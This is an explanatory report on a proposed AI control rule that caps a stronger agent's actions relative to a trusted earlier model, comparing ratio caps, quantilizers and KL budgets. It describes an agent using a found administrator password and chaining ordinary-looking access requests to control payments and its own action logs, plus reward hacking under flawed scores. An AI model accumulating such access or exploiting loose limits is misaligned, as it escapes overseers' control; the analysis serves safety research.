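# Limiting a Stronger AI Model to What an Earlier, Smaller Model Would Have Done

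## What the rule says and the terms it needs

AI developers often replace their models with more capable ones that nobody has yet watched work for long. One proposed safeguard allows the new model to act only in ways the old one might plausibly have acted, so that the old model's safety record applies at least partly to the new one.

Suppose a company has run an AI agent in its back office for a year. An agent here is a language model that acts through software tools as well as answering questions. This one reads the mail, books meetings, answers suppliers and enters payments. Over about 50,000 tasks, it has made ordinary mistakes (meetings in the wrong time zone, one invoice paid twice) but done no serious harm. The company can now get a far more capable model that could also renegotiate contracts and rewrite the accounting software. The new model did well in tests, but they lasted two weeks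 and covered few of the unusual situations that come up in a year. In this report, the old agent is the earlier model and the new one is the stronger model.

In this office, the rule would let the stronger model take an action in any situation only to the extent that the earlier model might have taken it. The stronger model could still strongly favor the best of the replies that the earlier model might have sent to a supplier, but it could not pay a bribe if the earlier model would never have paid one. Making "to the extent" and "might have" exact requires a few terms.

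### Policies, trajectories and distribution shift

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. The software around it then draws a token at random with those probabilities. The probability of a whole email or payment instruction is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. If the software always chose the most likely token instead of drawing at random, every probability would become 0 or 1, and the model could have done only one thing in each situation.

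An action's probability depends heavily on what we choose to count as a single action. A fifty-word reply in which each word had a 50% chance has a probability of 1 in $2^{50}$, about one in a quadrillion, yet the reply may be ordinary. A low probability is therefore a poor sign that an action is out of character. One has to either group all the wordings that do the same thing or compare the two models' probabilities for the same text.

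Changing a supplier's bank details as soon as an email requests it is an action of the grouped kind. An email arrives, apparently from a supplier, asking the company to pay future invoices into a different account. The earlier model nearly always forwards such requests to a clerk, who telephones the supplier, but about once in 1,000 times it changes the account straight away. Sometimes the request is genuine and the immediate change saves a day, and sometimes it is a fraud.

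A trajectory is the whole sequence of situations and actions in one task. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained and tested on and the ones it encounters now. Some shift comes from the world, as when a new law changes the format of invoices or forged emails become more convincing. Other shift comes from the agent's own actions. For example, if the stronger model merges three supplier lists into one, many later tasks will begin from a file that the earlier model never saw.

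The method in *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the operator knowing exactly how likely a candidate model is to take each action. The operator can therefore calculate how much risk switching models adds, if the environment stays the same. Nobody has an equivalent formula for changes in the environment, such as next year's forgeries.

Shift can be just a change in proportions, such as twice as many forged emails as before. An unprecedented situation is unlike anything in the earlier model's training or track record, so the model's behaviour there is untested. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, use a stricter definition. For them, an event is a set of possible histories, and it is unprecedented at a given moment if it has not happened before then. Their example is the agent being about to take an action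 that will probably send an email to the White House.

### A threshold, a ratio cap and a KL budget

There are three common ways to put a number on "might have".

A threshold forbids whatever the earlier model would almost never do. A reader proposed one form of it in reply to *To limit impact limit KL divergence*, a 2024 post by Bostock on the forum LessWrong. This version ranks the earlier model's possible actions from most to least likely, allows actions from the top of the list until their probabilities add up to 98%, and forbids the rest. Many language models already exclude unlikely tokens in a similar way before sampling one. In the office example, changing the bank account straight away falls into the forbidden 2%. The stronger model can choose freely among the allowed actions, so it may take one every time even if the earlier model gave it only a 3% chance.

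A ratio cap sets a limit $c$ such that the stronger model may take no action more than $c$ times as often as the earlier model would. Write $\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)$ for the probability that the earlier model takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)$ for the stronger model's probability once the rule is in force. Then the cap is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x) \le c \cdot \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x).$$

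With $c = 1$, the two models must behave identically. With $c = 10$, the stronger model may change the bank account on the spot at most once in 100 such emails. An action with probability zero under the earlier model stays forbidden at any $c$. Prinster and colleagues use this version. Their procedure derives the cap from the safe policy's record and the rate of violations the user declares acceptable, so the user doesn't have to guess $c$. The system then enforces the cap by drawing candidate actions and discarding some at random.

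A KL budget limits an average instead. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average, under the stronger model, of the logarithm of how much likelier it makes an action than the earlier model does:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)\, \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)}.$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Cohen and colleagues describe an observer who watches the actions without knowing which of the two policies is producing them. If the new policy is producing them, the KL divergence is the amount of evidence for this that the observer can expect to collect. Cohen and colleagues take the worst case over everything the agent might see.

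The budget is the total divergence from the earlier model allowed over a task. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for tracking such a budget, developed to address a different problem, the copying of copyrighted books. In one pairing, the method kept a 70-billion-parameter model close to a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained only on openly licensed text. Each answer has a budget, which the method spreads over the tokens. Where the two models agree, the unused part carries over to later tokens.

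If the stronger model is certain to change the bank account where the earlier model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, that adds $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats, to the KL divergence. A limit of 7 nats allows this once, and for the rest of the task the stronger model must behave almost exactly as the earlier one would. This leniency toward single rare actions bothered the reader who proposed the threshold. Even an action with one chance in a trillion under the earlier model adds only about 28 nats, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio. A ratio cap is stricter. As Prinster and colleagues note, it also limits KL divergence (to at most $\ln c$ per decision, since no term in the average can exceed that), whereas a limit on KL divergence does not cap any single ratio.

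### Two readings of "would have done"

Suppose the company asks the stronger model to pay a batch of invoices. While doing this, the model opens a shared folder, reads an old handover note that contains an administrator's password, and logs in with it. It now has access to the whole payment system. To apply the rule, we have to ask what the earlier model would have done.

The question might be what the earlier model would do next, given this history and this screen (the step-by-step reading), or how likely it would have been to reach this point at all, starting from the same request (the whole-task reading). Paying the invoices passes on the step-by-step reading because it is an unremarkable next step from the administrator's screen, even though the earlier model might have reached that screen only once in many thousands of tasks.

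A step-by-step check would catch a single glaring step on the way. The trouble comes from long routes made of mildly unusual ones. For a trajectory $\tau$ of $T$ steps, with $h_t$ for everything that has happened before step $t$, the ratios multiply:

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{old}}(\tau)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

In the ratio of a trajectory's probability under the stronger model to its probability under the earlier one, the environment's responses cancel because they are equally likely whichever model is acting. The ratios for the model's actions remain, and they multiply, so a cap of 1.5 at each of twenty steps allows a trajectory to be more than 3,300 times as likely as it was under the earlier model. The definition of a cap therefore has to include whether it applies to each step or to the whole trajectory.

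*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compared the two readings in experiments. For the whole-task reading, it measured how close policies were by occupancy, meaning how often each combination of situation and action occurs over a run. In one test, a policy gave insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Its training reward was flawed because it put saving money on insulin ahead of the patients' health. A policy can stay close to the trusted policy at every dose, giving only slightly less insulin each time, and still leave patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

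The scores for actual patient health (in thousands, with higher being better) support this. The trusted policy scored −72.6, and unrestrained training on the flawed reward scored −599.0. A KL penalty that kept action probabilities close to the trusted policy's brought the score back to −73.4, which prevented the disaster but did not improve on the trusted policy. The best occupancy penalty scored −47.6. These are medians over five simulator runs at the best setting of each penalty, so the exact margins matter less than the general finding that matching doses was not the same as matching outcomes.

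A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* has a similar impression of language models. In their view, the KL term keeps the prose natural sentence by sentence, but a model can still write fluent paragraphs that lead up to blatant cheating. This is an intuition rather than a measurement, but it fits the insulin result.

The step-by-step reading remains in use because it is easy to compute, requiring only the two models' probabilities for the action at hand. Laidlaw and colleagues had to train an extra network to estimate occupancy. They also point out that the two readings are the same for a chatbot that gives one answer and stops. The readings differ once a model holds long conversations or uses tools, as the office agent does.

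### Where the idea comes from

The ratio cap goes back to Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Her paper for a workshop at the AAAI-16 conference introduced the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of the actions a trusted policy would produce. In *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, the trusted policy weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth does at most ten times as much harm on average as the trusted policy, because no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as frequent as it is under that policy. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states this limit on frequency as a lemma, and it is a ratio cap with $c = 1/q$. To fit tasks of many steps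 into the theory, Carey treated a whole policy as one "action", which amounts to the whole-task reading.

The KL version developed separately, in the training of chatbots from human feedback. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to maximize the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Without the penalty, chatbots tend to learn to produce nonsense that scores well. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* traces KL control to dialogue agents in 2017. In 2019, the first project to apply human feedback to language models set a target for the divergence and automatically adjusted the penalty to hit it.

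This penalty differs from the rule in two ways. It usually compares the model with itself before that stage of training, not with a smaller predecessor that has a year of service. It also sets no firm limit, since a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any amount of drift. The penalty is also going out of use. According to Lambert, the training recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have no KL penalty, and his own team dropped it from its recipe for command-line agents after finding that a small one made training collapses milder but lowered the reward. A company that wanted the rule for its office agent in 2026 could not assume that ordinary training had supplied it.

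Bostock's 2024 proposal replaced Taylor's human with an AI model and applied the limit while the system is in use. The system runs an untrusted model beside a weaker one like GPT-4 and mixes their probabilities. A "power" budget, measured in KL divergence, limits how far the mix can move toward the untrusted model. Once the budget runs out, the system behaves as the weaker model would. Bostock conceded that the resulting bound on catastrophe is weak, and that security measures adequate for the weaker model might not hold against the stronger one.

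The rule uses the weaker model to limit what the stronger one does. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by contrast, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a strong model on a weak model's labels, hoping it would outperform the weak model.

### Four views of the rule

The argument for the rule is that it limits risk. If the earlier model would almost never do something terrible, and the stronger model can be at most a few times as likely to do it, then the stronger model will almost never do it either.

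Cohen and colleagues argue that the rule fails in unprecedented situations. An earlier model that learned by imitating people cannot reliably predict what they would do in such situations, so it must assign some probability to many actions, including ones they would never take. The stronger model can then take one of those actions and stay within its limit.

Others accept that problem and say the stronger model should stop or ask when the earlier model gives no useful guidance. Cohen and colleagues themselves propose a reference policy that asks for help when it is uncertain. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) combines the outputs of several models and explicitly allows abstaining (giving no answer).

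Another objection is that the rule gives up too much capability. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a test of an occupancy penalty in four small simulated worlds. In many cases, no penalty strength ranked the policy with the right goal above both the cautious policy and the cheating one, because a penalty strong enough to suppress the cheating also suppressed the improvement.

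These views differ on two factual questions, which are whether the earlier model's probabilities carry any information about safety in situations where nobody has tested it, and how much of the stronger model's value comes from things the earlier model would almost never have done. A company that wants the same invoices processed with fewer mistakes may lose little under a cap of ten. If it bought the new model to renegotiate contracts, which the old one never attempted, it may get no benefit from the purchase.

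## The case for the rule as a limit on risk

Supporters of the rule argue that nobody can write down everything an office agent must not do. A list might forbid bribes, leaked salaries and payments to strangers, but a capable model could still come up with a harmful act that no one had thought of. Giving the model a better goal has the same problem, because the goal would have to mention everything the company cares about. MIRI gives the example of a system whose goal is to cure cancer and which lowers cancer rates by making some other fatal disease more common.

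The rule works without such a list. Over a year, the earlier model had many opportunities to cause harm, including some that nobody has noticed, and it seldom took them. The rule keeps the stronger model's behavior close to that record, whether the model is well-meaning, confused or hostile, as long as something outside the model enforces the rule.

### Why a ratio cap limits every kind of harm

Let $h(\tau)$ be the harm that results from trajectory $\tau$, in any unit: dollars lost, people injured, or simply 1 if a certain disaster happens and 0 if it doesn't. The only requirement is that $h$ never falls below zero. Now apply a ratio cap $c$ to whole trajectories, so that for every $\tau$

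$$P_{\text{new}}(\tau) \le c \cdot P_{\text{old}}(\tau).$$

Multiply both sides by $h(\tau)$. Because $h$ is never negative, the inequality keeps its direction. Then add up over all possible trajectories:

$$\sum_\tau P_{\text{new}}(\tau)\, h(\tau) \;\le\; c \sum_\tau P_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, h(\tau).$$

The left side is the stronger model's expected harm per task, and the sum on the right is the earlier model's. So on average, the stronger model does at most $c$ times as much harm as the earlier model would have done on the same task.

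The derivation does not depend on what $h$ is, so the bound holds for every kind of harm at once, including kinds the company discovers only later. Suppose the company learns after three years that its agents' friendly replies to suppliers had been revealing product launch dates. Under a cap of 10, the stronger model revealed at most ten times as much as the earlier model would have.

A looser rule can't guarantee the same limit on expected harm. If the stronger model takes just one action eleven times as often as the earlier model, and all the harm comes from that action, then the expected harm is eleven times as high. If the harm could come from any action, the rule has to cap how much more often the stronger model takes each one.

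Suppose the earlier model writes 100 independent drafts of what to do, and the stronger model chooses one. The stronger model can do something terrible only if at least one draft is terrible, and the chance of that is at most 100 times the chance that a single draft is terrible. This arrangement therefore satisfies a ratio cap of 100, however clever or malicious the stronger model's choice is.

### The quantilizer

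Jessica Taylor's quantilizer makes fuller use of the same cap. Its top group consists of the best-scoring actions whose probabilities under the trusted policy add up to $q$, and it picks among them with the trusted policy's own relative frequencies. With the earlier model as the trusted policy, each action in the top group gets the probability

$$\pi_q(a \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)}{q},$$

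and everything else gets zero. If the last action to enter would push the total above $q$, it gets only what is left, so the cap of $c = 1/q$ holds for every action.

Suppose a supplier announces a price rise. The earlier model accepts it 60% of the time, asks for a delay 25%, asks for a discount 10%, offers a longer contract in return for the old price 4%, and threatens to leave 1%. The stronger model judges the longer contract best and the discount second best. With $q = 0.1$, it can give a reply at most ten times as often as the earlier model did. It therefore offers the longer contract only 40% of the time, however sure it is that this is the best reply, and asks for a discount the other 60%.

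Taylor proved that a quantilizer achieves the highest expected score for a given limit on risk when nobody knows what the harm is. Since the harm could lie in any action, a strategy's worst possible expected harm is the earlier model's expected harm times the largest ratio between the strategy's probability for an action and the earlier model's. Limiting expected harm to ten times the earlier model's therefore means that no action can have more than ten times its old probability. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so the highest average score comes from raising the best action to its limit, then the next best, until no probability is left. The result is a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$. Any other choice within the limit moves probability from a higher-scoring action to a lower-scoring one. A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers* on LessWrong considers this theorem the important part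 of Taylor's work, more so than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy.

Carey's 2019 post *When to use quantilization* explains why the guarantee is lost if the agent, instead of choosing at random, takes the single action with the best score after subtracting a penalty for being unusual. Such an agent takes the same action every time, and all the hidden harm might be in that action. If the earlier model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking it, the agent is 1,000 times as likely as the earlier model to take it. Where the possible actions form a continuum, this ratio has no limit.

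Quantilizers also answer an old objection to modest goals, which is that an agent that accepts any good-enough action might decide to build a second, unrestrained agent. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will rarely do this if the trusted policy would hardly ever do it. Similarly, if an earlier model never set up other agents to negotiate with suppliers, a stronger model limited to its behavior would also avoid doing so.

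### What a given risk buys

If an earlier model causes a certain harm in one task per million, a successor with a cap of $c = 100$ can cause it in at most one task in 10,000. That may be acceptable for a single office, but a service that handles a million tasks a day could average up to 100 cases a day instead of one.

In return, the stronger model picks from the best 1% of what the earlier model would have done. If the scores of the earlier model's actions follow a normal distribution, the top 1% average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. The table shows other caps for the same service.

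| Ratio cap | Share of the earlier model's actions in use | Average score, in standard deviations above the earlier model's | Expected cases of harm a day, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | best 10% | 1.8 | 10 |
| 100 | best 1% | 2.7 | 100 |
| 1,000 | best 0.1% | 3.4 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | best 0.01% | 4.0 | 10,000 |

Each row multiplies the risk by ten and adds less to the score than the row before, so most of the benefit comes from the early rows. Choosing the best of 100 drafts is a simpler method that satisfies the same cap as the third row and gives about 2.5 standard deviations, only slightly less than the quantilizer.

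A company that can put a dollar value on the harm can work out where to set the cap. Suppose a standard deviation in the score is worth \$10 a task and each case of harm costs \$100,000, or an average of ten cents a task under the earlier model. A cap of 100 gains about \$27 a task at a possible cost of \$10. A cap of 1,000 gains \$34 at a possible cost of \$100. The best guaranteed net gain comes at a cap of about 40. Carey's post describes the same trade-off in general terms. If the score barely differs between actions, the agent should imitate the trusted policy. If the trusted policy does no hidden harm, the agent can safely optimize among the actions that policy might take.

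These are worst-case figures. A stronger model reaches the full hundredfold increase only if every harmful action is in the top group, either because the score is badly wrong or because the model is trying to do harm. If harm is unrelated to the score, the rate stays at one in a million.

### Why a KL budget is a much weaker limit

A ratio cap of $e$ (about 2.7) keeps the KL divergence to 1 nat or less, so one might expect a budget of 1 nat to give similar protection. For rare events it gives hardly any. Say that an event has probability $p$ under the earlier model and $r$ under the stronger one. The cheapest way to make the event more likely is to scale it up and scale everything else down evenly. The divergence is then

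$$r \ln\frac{r}{p} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-p}.$$

If $p$ is one in a million, a budget of 1 nat allows $r$ to rise to about 9.5%, and a budget of about 13.8 nats ($\ln 1{,}000{,}000$) allows the event to become certain. A ratio cap of $e$ keeps $r$ below three in a million.

The reason is that KL divergence is an average of logarithms. Going from one in a million to 9.5% is a 95,000-fold increase, but the logarithm of 95,000 is only about 11.5, and it counts only in the 9.5% of tasks where the event happens. That contributes 1.09 nats, and the slightly lower probability of everything else subtracts 0.09, for a total of about 1 nat. Budgets in experiments can be larger. Cohen and colleagues allowed 10 or 20 nats for one short conversation, and 10 nats can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 76%.

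The weak bound that Bostock conceded in *To limit impact limit KL divergence* comes from the same arithmetic. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between the futures that follow from two models' actions is no greater than the divergence between the actions themselves, so a budget on actions also limits catastrophes. But the limit is roughly the budget divided by $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the earlier model's catastrophe rate. It is therefore proportional to the budget and depends only weakly on how safe the earlier model was. If $p$ falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the probability of catastrophe that a budget of 1 nat permits falls only from 9.5% to 4.3%. Under a ratio cap, the permitted probability would fall by the same factor of a million as $p$.

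The looser limit adds little performance. If scores are normally distributed, a limit of 1 nat allows the average score to rise by at most 1.4 standard deviations. A quantilizer with a cap of about 5 achieves the same increase while keeping the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about five in a million.

One reader proposed the 98% threshold as a remedy. In the reader's example, the stronger model can't take an action that would kill someone if the earlier model never has more than a 1% chance of taking it. This works when a few actions make up most of the earlier model's probability, because the deadly action then falls into the least likely 2%, which the threshold bans completely. A ratio cap would still allow it occasionally. The threshold fails when the probability is spread over many actions. Suppose the earlier model chooses evenly among 100 contractors, one of whom is a fraud.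 The threshold excludes only two of them, and if the fraud isn't one of those two, the stronger model may hire him every time. A ratio cap of 10 would limit that to one time in ten, and a company could apply both rules.

### Scores with heavy tails

A KL budget permits large increases in rare events, but a model trained to maximize a score will use the budget that way only if doing so raises the score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when it would. The paper writes the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of what the model does and $X$ is the error in the score. The result depends on how often very large errors occur.

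A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Insurance claims and personal fortunes often have heavy tails, since most are ordinary in size but a few are thousands of times larger. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the trusted policy's scores have a heavy tail, then for any target average score, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

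The construction is simple. Choose a very high score $t$, and raise the probability of scoring above $t$ to $m/t$, for some fixed number $m$. Since those outcomes score at least $t$ each, they add at least $m$ to the average. The divergence is at most about

$$\frac{m}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{P_{\text{old}}(U > t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the penalty shrinks toward zero as $t$ rises. If the tail were exponential, the logarithm would grow in proportion to $t$, and the penalty would never fall below a fixed amount.

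For instance, suppose the earlier model's chance of scoring above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so its average score is 1.5. Its chance of scoring above 10,000 is then one in a trillion. A stronger model that aims for such scores once in 1,000 tasks, and otherwise behaves exactly like the earlier model, has an average score of 16.5. It is a billion times more likely than the earlier model to score above 10,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats. A ratio cap of 100 would keep the chance of such scores at or below one in ten billion.

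If extreme scores are nearly always errors, this strategy brings no real benefit. Kwa and colleagues show that when the true value $V$ has a light tail, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the trusted policy must have nearly the same average $V$. The "catastrophe" in their title is therefore that the optimization achieves nothing, and it need not involve any damage. If $V$ itself has a heavy tail, though, it could fall without limit, according to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier post on the same result. The post adds that someone watching the model would have trouble noticing, since it acts like the trusted policy nearly all the time.

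Applying the budget to whole tasks instead of individual steps doesn't help. The proof for language models works by raising the probability of entire trajectories, so it applies in both cases.

This problem probably doesn't arise for reward models like the two that Kwa and colleagues tested, which were open models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Across tens of thousands of texts, the scores mostly looked normally distributed. The researchers also searched for the token strings that the larger model would score highest. A chatbot that 1% of the time produced the best string they found would use about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. They proved that weakening the KL penalty makes the true value rise without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has a light but unbounded tail. However, they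 doubt that the error is independent of the true value in reality.

The office agent is a worse case than a chatbot, because its score would probably involve money. Financial returns have heavy tails, and an agent trying to save as much as possible on contracts could get an enormous score from one corrupted entry in the accounts. Even so, the theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training would increase both the reward and the divergence. They are more worried about a fixed KL budget. Better work and more extreme errors both use up that budget, so once the errors raise the score enormously, the model scores highest by giving up the better work.

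The earlier post suggests either capping the largest ratio, as a quantilizer does, or keeping the score within fixed limits, such as −1 to 1. Both still allow real improvement when errors have heavy tails. But Kwa and colleagues observe that a stock-trading agent whose profits are cut off at a fixed limit would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Other measures of distance

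Other measures can be stricter or looser than KL divergence. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes replacing KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence in training on human preferences. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference policy's, under the new policy, and subtracts 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so the chi-squared divergence penalizes large ratios far more.

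Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. It is easy to explain: a distance of 0.01 means that no outcome's probability differs by more than one percentage point. Cohen and colleagues proved that it makes a bad safety limit even when the trusted policy is perfect. An agent that maximizes its score under such a limit takes probability away from ordinary behavior and adds it only to the actions with the highest achievable score, even if the trusted policy would never take them. People want a limit because the highest-scoring actions may be ways of cheating, so these are the wrong actions to make more likely.

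The table shows how likely one event can become under each measure. The size of each limit is arbitrary, and the useful comparison is across each row.

| Limit | Event with a 1 in a million chance under the earlier model | 1 in a trillion | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap of $e$ | 2.7 in a million | 2.7 in a trillion | impossible |
| Chi-squared divergence of 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | impossible |
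| KL divergence of 1 nat | 9.5% | 4.3% | impossible |
| Total variation of 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Cohen and colleagues prefer KL divergence to total variation because of the property shown in the last column. An outcome that is impossible under the trusted policy stays impossible under any policy with a finite KL divergence from it. But language models give hardly any text a probability of exactly zero, so the columns for rare events matter more for them.

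Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), in *RL's Razor*, compared ways of training a model on a new task and found that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on that task, determined how much the model forgot of its earlier abilities. KL divergence is an average, so it can capture a change in overall performance such as forgetting, but a one-in-a-million disaster adds almost nothing to it until such disasters have become common.

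### What the guarantee assumes

The bound is relative to the earlier model's rate of harm, so the company can turn it into a figure such as one in 10,000 only if it knows that rate. The figure is reassuring only if the rate is very low, and a year without serious harm in 50,000 tasks doesn't establish a rate as low as one in a million.

The rate must also count only harm, without subtracting any good the earlier model did by accident. Suppose the earlier model sometimes makes suppliers an unusual offer. Half of these offers lose \$1,000 and half gain \$1,000, for reasons that don't appear in the score, so the average result is zero. A stronger model with a cap of only 2 could unknowingly choose just the losing half and lose \$1,000 every time.

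Carey gives the general formula. Let $k$ be the trusted policy's average hidden loss after subtracting hidden gains, and let $b$ be the largest hidden gain that any action can bring. A quantilizer's average hidden loss is then at most

$$\frac{k}{q} + b\left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right).$$

With $k = 0$, $b = 1{,}000$ and $q = 1/2$, this gives the \$1,000 in the example. If hidden gains have no upper limit, the formula gives no guarantee, and Carey proves that only exact imitation of the trusted policy has a guarantee. MIRI lists this as a weakness of the quantilizer, which behaves poorly when ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly. Assuming an upper limit seems reasonable for entering invoices, because a correctly entered invoice can do only so much good. The assumption is harder to defend for negotiating contracts.

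Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed score. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, so an unrestrained agent maximized its score by falling over. The quantilizers did better than the unrestrained agent on the true measure in all three tasks. The strictest selection, with $q = 0.01$, also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. The theorems are about exact probabilities, whereas Carey's quantilizers learned from a few hundred recorded games and could only approximate the trusted policy.

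Finally, the cap has to cover whole trajectories, because caps on single steps multiply over a task. Cohen and colleagues likewise advise developers to count the total KL divergence over an episode rather than the amount per token. This makes the rule much stricter than it sounds. If the office agent needs twenty steps to finish a task and the cap for the whole task is 100, it can make each step, on average, only about 1.26 times as likely as the earlier model would have.

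## What distribution shift does to the limit

A ratio cap limits the stronger model's harm relative to the harm the earlier model would do on the same tasks. But the company only knows how the earlier model did on last year's tasks. This year's tasks can differ because the outside world has changed, or because the stronger model's actions lead it into situations the earlier model rarely reached.

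### When the outside world changes

Suppose the earlier model does serious harm in one in a million familiar tasks and in one in 1,000 unfamiliar ones, such as invoices under a new tax law. Last year nearly all its tasks were familiar. This year 5% are unfamiliar, so its rate of harm would be

$$0.95 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} + 0.05 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx \frac{51}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

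With a cap of 100, the stronger model could do harm in about 0.5% of tasks, although the limit estimated from last year's record was 0.01%. The cap still holds, because the stronger model does at most 100 times as much harm as the earlier model would do this year. But a service that handles a million tasks a day and had accepted up to 100 cases of harm a day could now have up to 5,100.

Of the 51 cases per million, 50 come from unfamiliar tasks, so a better record on familiar tasks would barely lower the total. To return to 0.01%, the company would have to lower the cap from 100 to about 2. If scores are normally distributed, this would reduce the average gain from 2.7 standard deviations to 0.8. A company that could recognize unfamiliar tasks might do better by keeping the cap of 100 for familiar tasks and making the stronger model behave exactly like the earlier one on the rest. The limit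 would then be about 145 cases per million.

The company could not have inferred this risk from a year without serious cases. If 50 of last year's 50,000 tasks were unfamiliar, the expected number of serious cases was only 0.1, so the company had a 90% chance of seeing none. It could keep running the earlier model on a sample of new tasks to measure the current rate. But at 51 per million, even another 50,000 tasks would produce only two or three cases on average, and by then the tasks may have changed again.

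The jump from one in a million to one in 1,000 is made up, but AI systems do get much worse on unfamiliar inputs. Plaut collects examples in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. Neural networks trained to detect pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays did worse on other hospitals'. US accident investigators found that a self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify someone crossing the street away from a crosswalk.

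In another of Plaut's examples, an agent learned to play a video game called CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. By the end of training, it collected the coin about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and continued to the right-hand wall, still skillfully avoiding gaps and enemies. Getting the coin and going to the wall had required the same moves during training, so the training data could not determine which goal the agent would learn.

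An office agent can have the same problem. As long as only the finance director uses the finance director's email account, "obey the director" and "obey messages from this account" lead to the same actions. If a thief gets into the account, the two rules lead to different actions. Nobody can tell from 50,000 ordinary tasks which rule the earlier model learned, so its rate of harm after such a break-in could be close to 0 or close to 1.

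Thieves also look for such situations, and a company that buys a stronger model usually wants to give it new kinds of work. Both raise the share of unfamiliar tasks, and Prinster and colleagues' calculation of added risk covers neither.

### When the model's own actions lead somewhere new

A cap of 1.1 on each step means that no action's probability can rise by more than 10% over the earlier model's, but over a task of 200 steps the ratios can multiply to $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million. A course of events with a one in a billion chance under the earlier model could then happen in almost one task in five. Keeping the ratio for the whole task below 100 would require a cap of about 1.023 on each step.

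Two hundred steps is not unusually long. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies software-repair agents that can take up to 80 turns per task, with many tokens in each turn.

A stronger model could use this room to carry out a plan made of ordinary steps. Suppose that when the earlier model lacks permission to do something, it usually asks a clerk to do it, but one time in ten it requests permanent access for itself. Managers are used to these requests and approve them. In a task with ten such opportunities, an agent that requested access every time would gain control of the supplier list, the payment system and the logs of its own actions. The earlier model would do this in about one in ten billion such tasks. With a cap of 5 on each step, the stronger model can request access half the time, so it gets all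 ten permissions in about one in 1,000 tasks. With a cap of 10, it can get them in every task. Someone checking any single request would see something the earlier model did regularly.

A cap of 100 on the whole trajectory keeps the chance of all ten requests to at most one in 100 million. This works even if nobody recognizes the plan, because the limit depends only on the cap and on how rarely the earlier model would have made that combination of choices.

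The same cap also limits harm in dangerous situations that the earlier model hardly ever reached. In the example of the agent that finds an administrator's password in a shared folder, the earlier model might behave terribly with administrator access, but it would rarely have logged in, so the average harm from this over a whole task is small. The stronger model can cause at most 100 times that average. A cap on each step limits what the stronger model does after logging in, but only loosely limits how often it logs in.

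A cap on whole tasks still leaves a gap, because one task can affect the next. If the stronger model gives itself access in one task and uses it in another, the two caps of 100 multiply to a combined cap of 10,000. Where many tasks share the same files and permissions, a year of work is effectively one long trajectory. The company could undo every change after each task, but then an office agent would be of little use.

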